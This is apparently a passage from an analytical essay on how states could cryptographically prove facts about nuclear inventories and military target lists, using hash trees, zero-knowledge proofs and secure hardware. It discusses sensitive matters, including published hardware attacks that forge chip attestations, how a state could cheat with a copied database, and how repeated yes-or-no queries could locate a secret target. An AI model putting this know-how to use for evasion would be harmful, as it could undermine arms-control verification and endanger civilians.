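Nuclear arms control specialists proposed a simple form of this two decades ago. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter in a 2005 US National Academies study of how to monitor warheads, describes a circular problem. States will exchange detailed inventories only once they trust each other, but they need those inventories to build trust. If they start by exchanging only totals, the totals are easy to falsify, and the states lose the chance to check what happens to the weapons before the detailed exchange.

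The proposed solution is for the state to hand over the detailed inventory at once, as a set of commitments like those proposed for a data centre's traffic. For each record, the state calculates a hash, a short code that fixes the record's content. Nobody can work out a record from its hash or find a second record with the same hash, so the state can keep the record secret for years before anyone checks it against the hash.

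Inspectors check a sample. They pick some hashes at random, the state hands over the matching records, and the inspectors visit the sites to see whether the records are right. Suppose a country has 500 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 100 of them. Inspecting ten missiles at random gives an 89.5% chance of finding at least one of the 100. Inspectors who were 90% sure beforehand that the country was complying, and who found nothing wrong, could afterwards be

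0.9 / (1 − 0.895 × 0.1) ≈ 99%

sure of it.

### A million records under one code

A large database would need a long list of hashes, so newer schemes join them into a tree. With eight records, the state hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single code, the root, is left:

```
                root
           /            \
       h1234            h5678
       /   \            /   \
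     h12   h34        h56   h78
     / \   / \        / \   / \
    h1 h2 h3 h4      h5 h6 h7 h8
```

The state publishes only the root. To prove later that record 3 was in the declaration, it hands over the record and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. An inspector hashes record 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result matches the published root, record 3 was in the declaration, and the inspector has confirmed this without seeing the other seven records.

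Each doubling of the database adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, a state can use 20 hashes to prove that a particular record is in a database of a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes.

Hashing alone doesn't hide short, predictable data. Suppose the US hashed the location of each of its targets in Iran, rounded to a 10-metre square. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, or 16.5 billion such squares. Iranian analysts who obtained the hashes could hash every square in the country and look for matches. At a billion guesses a second, they would have the whole target list in under 20 seconds.

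To prevent this, the state adds a long random number to each record before hashing it. If the number has 128 bits, a guesser has to try up to 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities for each square, which would take about 10^22 years at the same speed. The state stores the random number with the record and reveals both together.

### Opening the declaration piece by piece

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed using the tree for a declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites. The US wanted a full list at the start of talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the US would use the list to choose bombing targets if the talks failed. Under the plan, North Korea would write the full list, publish the tree's root, and reveal the entries one at a time as negotiations progressed.

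The tree has an entry for every point on a map grid, at each minute of latitude and longitude. That makes 7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points, each 18 steps below the root. North Korea was likely to declare only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the entries would record that nothing is there. Because empty points have entries too, the US could name any point where a satellite picked up suspicious activity, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared a site there. Inspectors would visit a declared site later as planned, but an undeclared one would trigger a special inspection, which gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the outset.

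Hash functions can become less secure over time. The National Academies gave SHA-1 as an example of a hash function that would prevent cheating, but Philippe and colleagues note that researchers have since made two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A state with that ability could prepare two versions of a record with the same hash, one describing a radar and the other a clinic, and later reveal whichever suited it. Using two hash functions together reduces the risk, because the state would have to break both to cheat.

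The escrow suits records of a state's own forces, since inspectors can go and look at what an opened entry describes. It works badly for intelligence about the inspectors' own country, because opening an entry would show them what the state is trying to keep secret from them.

Inspectors could check some rules by seeing only part of each record. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a tracking system in which every field of a warhead's record has its own hash, so a state can reveal a date without revealing the location next to it. If an agreement required armed forces to review each target record once a year, inspectors could pick ten records at random and ask only for the date of each one's last review. If 30% of the records were overdue, the inspectors would have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

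### Proving a claim about the whole list

Some rules can't be checked by sampling. Suppose two states agree on a list of protected places, mostly hospitals and schools, and each promises that its target list includes none of them. If one school were listed among thousands of legitimate targets, a sample of ten would almost certainly miss it.

A zero-knowledge proof can cover the whole list. It is a file that shows the other side that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *zkSBOM* (2026), a proposal for sharing lists of software components, describes a type that lets the owner of a committed list prove that a particular item isn't on it, without revealing the other items or how many there are. A state could produce one such proof for each hospital and school.

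Gu, Fang and Nawab (2024), in *PoneglyphDB*, describe a way to compare two entire lists at once. A small example with numbered map squares shows how it works. The protected places are in squares 4 and 9, and the secret targets are in squares 2, 7 and 11. The state merges the two lists in order:

2, 4, 7, 9, 11

It then proves that the merged list contains exactly the entries of the two original lists, and that each number is larger than the one before. A square that was on both lists would appear twice, and the numbers would stop rising at that point. (If several targets share a square, the state first removes the repeats and proves that it has done so correctly.)

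Now suppose there is a school in square 7 instead of square 9. The honest merged list is 2, 4, 7, 7, 11, which gives the overlap away. To hide it, the state changes one of the 7s to an 8. A standard test catches this by adding the same number, X, to every entry and multiplying the results. With X = 10:

- true entries: 12 × 14 × 17 × 17 × 21 = 1,019,592
- altered entries: 12 × 14 × 17 × 18 × 21 = 1,079,568

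Because the products differ, the two lists must be different. Two different lists of five numbers can give equal products for at most four values of X. Gu and colleagues' system uses 254-bit numbers, so a random X will practically never be one of those four.

The state does the arithmetic on data it has already committed to, and the proof reveals only that the results agree. The inspectors don't see the products, which they could otherwise use to test guesses about the targets. The software derives X from a hash of the commitments, so the state can't pick a convenient value.

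### How long the proofs take

| Source | What the proof covers | Time to make | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and Zhukov | One change to a warhead's record follows the treaty's rules | 33 minutes | 384 bytes | 0.02 seconds |
| Gu and colleagues | The answer to a database query over 60,000 rows | 3 minutes | 9 kB | 0.6 seconds |
| Avramov and colleagues | A vector search over 1 million items | 0.8 seconds | 16.5 kB | 0.04 seconds |
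| Avramov and colleagues | A vector search over 100 million items | 2 seconds | 16.5 kB | 0.07 seconds |

With 240,000 rows, proving the result of the same query took Gu and colleagues 683 seconds. At that rate, a million rows would take about 47 minutes. Their query added up figures, so comparing two lists might take more or less time. But a state that had to give a proof once a month could easily wait a few hours. *VerfGraph* (2026) extends such proofs to graph databases, which store the links between records, such as the one between a brigade and its headquarters.

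Perry and Zhukov's system spends much of its 33 minutes running an American hash function and a Russian one together, because neither country would trust the other's alone. Part of the calculation takes about 826,000 steps with the American function and about 4,000 with one designed for this kind of proof.

The vector searches in the table come from *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that lets the owner of a secret index prove that it searched the index properly. The proof is fast because a search visits only a small part of the index, while a claim about a whole list has to cover every row. Longer vectors slow it down. With 960 numbers per item instead of 128, a proof over a million items took 37 seconds.

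In principle, an army could use this system to show that its model had answered from a declared document store. But Avramov and colleagues designed it for customers, who are supposed to see the results of their own searches. It hides the index but reveals the question and the answer, so an inspector who checked an army's searches this way would read the target records that came back, unless someone built a further proof to conceal them. The proof also confirms only that the search followed the agreed steps, so it is just as valid when the search misses the closest match. In these tests, the search found the closest match more than 90% of the time.

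### Trusting a chip instead

Secure hardware can give a similar answer more quickly. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or alter. The processor hashes the program, then uses a secret key inside the chip to sign a statement of what ran, a process called attestation. Two states could agree on a short program that compares a target list with a protected list and prints yes or no. Inspectors would check the signature without seeing the target list.

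*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of relying on protected hardware. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the service that vouches for its keys, and assume that no secrets leak through side channels such as timing. Every search must also run on the protected hardware in case somebody asks about it later, whereas a state can produce a cryptographic proof on demand. China would probably have to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which are all American.

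The inspectors' bigger worry is that the inspected state has the machine in its own building. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines, which let them forge attestations, and also used the attack to undermine Nvidia's protections for AI chips. A few weeks earlier, a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium had published Battering RAM, which broke Intel and AMD protections on older memory with a $50 device. StackWarp, which the German research centre CISPA published in January 2026, lets whoever controls the host machine interfere with programs in AMD's protected area without any extra device.

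AMD has released patches for StackWarp. But Intel and AMD say their protections aren't meant to stop physical attacks like TEE.fail, and a government would have full physical access to the machine. The two states could guard the machine together, but readable records would still have to go inside, which is also the drawback of a jointly guarded data centre.

### A second database

No cryptographic method can show that a committed database is the only one, or the one that officers use. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, according to Baker, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then made it easier for the agency to investigate suspicious sites, often after tips from intelligence services. Baker knows of no major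 failure under the stronger rules. But those rules work because nuclear plants are large and fixed in place, so similar rules would help less with databases, which can be copied onto a disk.

Perry and Zhukov argue that a state keeping a fake warhead database might lose track of real weapons, and that other states might notice the fake didn't match their satellite images. These risks are a weaker safeguard against faking target data. A state could copy its real target list, delete the entries that break the rule, and commit to the copy. Its officers would keep using the original, so they wouldn't lose track of anything. The deleted entries would describe places in another country, so satellite images of the cheating state wouldn't reveal that they were missing.

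Gu and colleagues suggest that an auditor whom both sides trust should read the raw data and confirm that the commitment matches it. This works for a hospital with a regulator, but rival armed forces would still have to agree on who could read their records.

War would provide a partial check. After a missile hit a building, the victim could ask the attacker to prove that the building was on the target list it had committed to, much as the US could ask North Korea about a suspicious site. A single failure to prove this would mean little, since forces sometimes have good reason to attack places that aren't on any list yet. But if dozens of fixed buildings hit on the first day of a war weren't on the committed list, the attacker had probably planned the strikes from another one. This evidence would come too late to protect the people in the buildings, though it might deter a government that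 expected to be asked.

### Wrong and outdated records

A state can give a valid proof about a database even when the records in it are wrong. If the American database described the school in Minab as part of a naval base, as most press accounts say, the US could have proved that no site coded as a school was on its target list, even though this school was on it.

A protected list that both countries had written would have worked better. Iran knew where the school was. If Iran had listed the school and the US had then tried to prove that none of its targets were on the list, the attempt would have failed. American officials would have found the overlap privately and could have corrected the record before giving their answer. For this kind of error, checking the targets in preparation for the proof might save more lives than the proof itself.

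These methods detect only exact matches. If a target record's coordinates are 12 metres from the school's listed point, they fall in a different 10-metre square, and the software would find no overlap. The list would have to include every square the school's grounds cover, which is at least 24 for a plot of 60 by 40 metres, and probably a margin around them. At Minab, the school stood right beside the base, so a wide margin would have covered part of a military site.

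That remedy isn't available when the other side doesn't know about an error or prefers not to mention it. A state could prove that every record has a review date within the past year, but a clerk can change the date without looking at a photograph.

### Records that change after the proof

A state could take a hospital off its target list in the morning, make the proof at noon and restore the entry in the evening. A good remedy is for the state to make a new commitment at regular intervals and include the previous one in it, so that it can't rewrite its history later. The National Academies suggested a program that would send out a new hash whenever the official database changed. Perry and Zhukov's system does this for each event in a warhead's life. They estimate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

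The two sides also have to agree on which version is current. Qiu and colleagues can prove that a search ran on a particular snapshot of a database, but their proof doesn't show that the snapshot is the latest one. They leave that to a separate mechanism, such as a signed public log.

Frequent commitments could reveal that an attack is near. If the US normally changed 200 target records a day and one night changed 5,000, the country receiving the commitments would see the surge. A single commitment at the same hour each day would hide the surge, but it would also hide any entry the US added after one commitment and deleted before the next.

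### What a yes or no gives away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the answer, but the answer itself can be valuable intelligence. Russia could again disguise a launcher as a hospital, this time one on the protected list. If the US proved that no listed place was a target, Russia would learn that the launcher was still safe, and if the US refused, Russia would have reason to suspect that the launcher had been found.

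A rival could also combine answers to learn more than any single one reveals. Suppose it could ask any yes-or-no question about one target in Iran. It could start by asking whether the target was in the northern half of the country, then halve the remaining area with each question. After 34 answers it would have the right 10-metre square, because Iran contains about 16.5 billion such squares, which is fewer than 2^34. Gu and colleagues warn that customers could design a series of queries to extract private data, and they leave the owner to decide which queries to answer.

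An agreement could reduce this risk by setting the questions in advance. The two sides could also change the protected list at most once a year, add places only in large batches, and accept only places that both can recognise as civilian from public sources. If a proof then failed, nobody outside the state being checked would know which of several hundred new entries had caused it. Some information would still leak, and each government would have to judge whether that was acceptable.

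Opening single fields carries a similar risk, because fields depend on one another. In Perry and Zhukov's example, one opened entry shows that a warhead was in Texas for maintenance. Since maintenance doesn't involve transport, the previous entry must also place the warhead in Texas, although nobody opened that entry's location field.

### Who has tried it?

The most advanced attempt concerns nuclear warheads, which the US and Russia already track in databases. Perry and Zhukov worked on it with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, which showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The test records were invented, but retired Pentagon staff who knew the warhead databases helped to write realistic rules. Perry and Zhukov also point to a 1990 proposal that is closer to an order of battle, in which the physicist Richard Garwin suggested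 using commitments to declare and check NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe.

For military AI, researchers have proposed commitments to the text that enters a data centre and to the logs of AI-enabled weapons. Those proposals concern what a system did and don't include proofs about the contents of a targeting database. Gu, Avramov, Qiu and their colleagues built their database and search systems for commercial uses such as health research and patent searches. None of this work reports a trial on a military document store, though a government might not announce one.

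Before the first proof, two states adapting these methods would have to agree on a map grid, a set of fields and the meaning of each code, so each would have to tell the other roughly how its target records are organised. The US would disclose little new, because its published manuals already describe MIDB's main fields and codes, but China has published nothing comparable.
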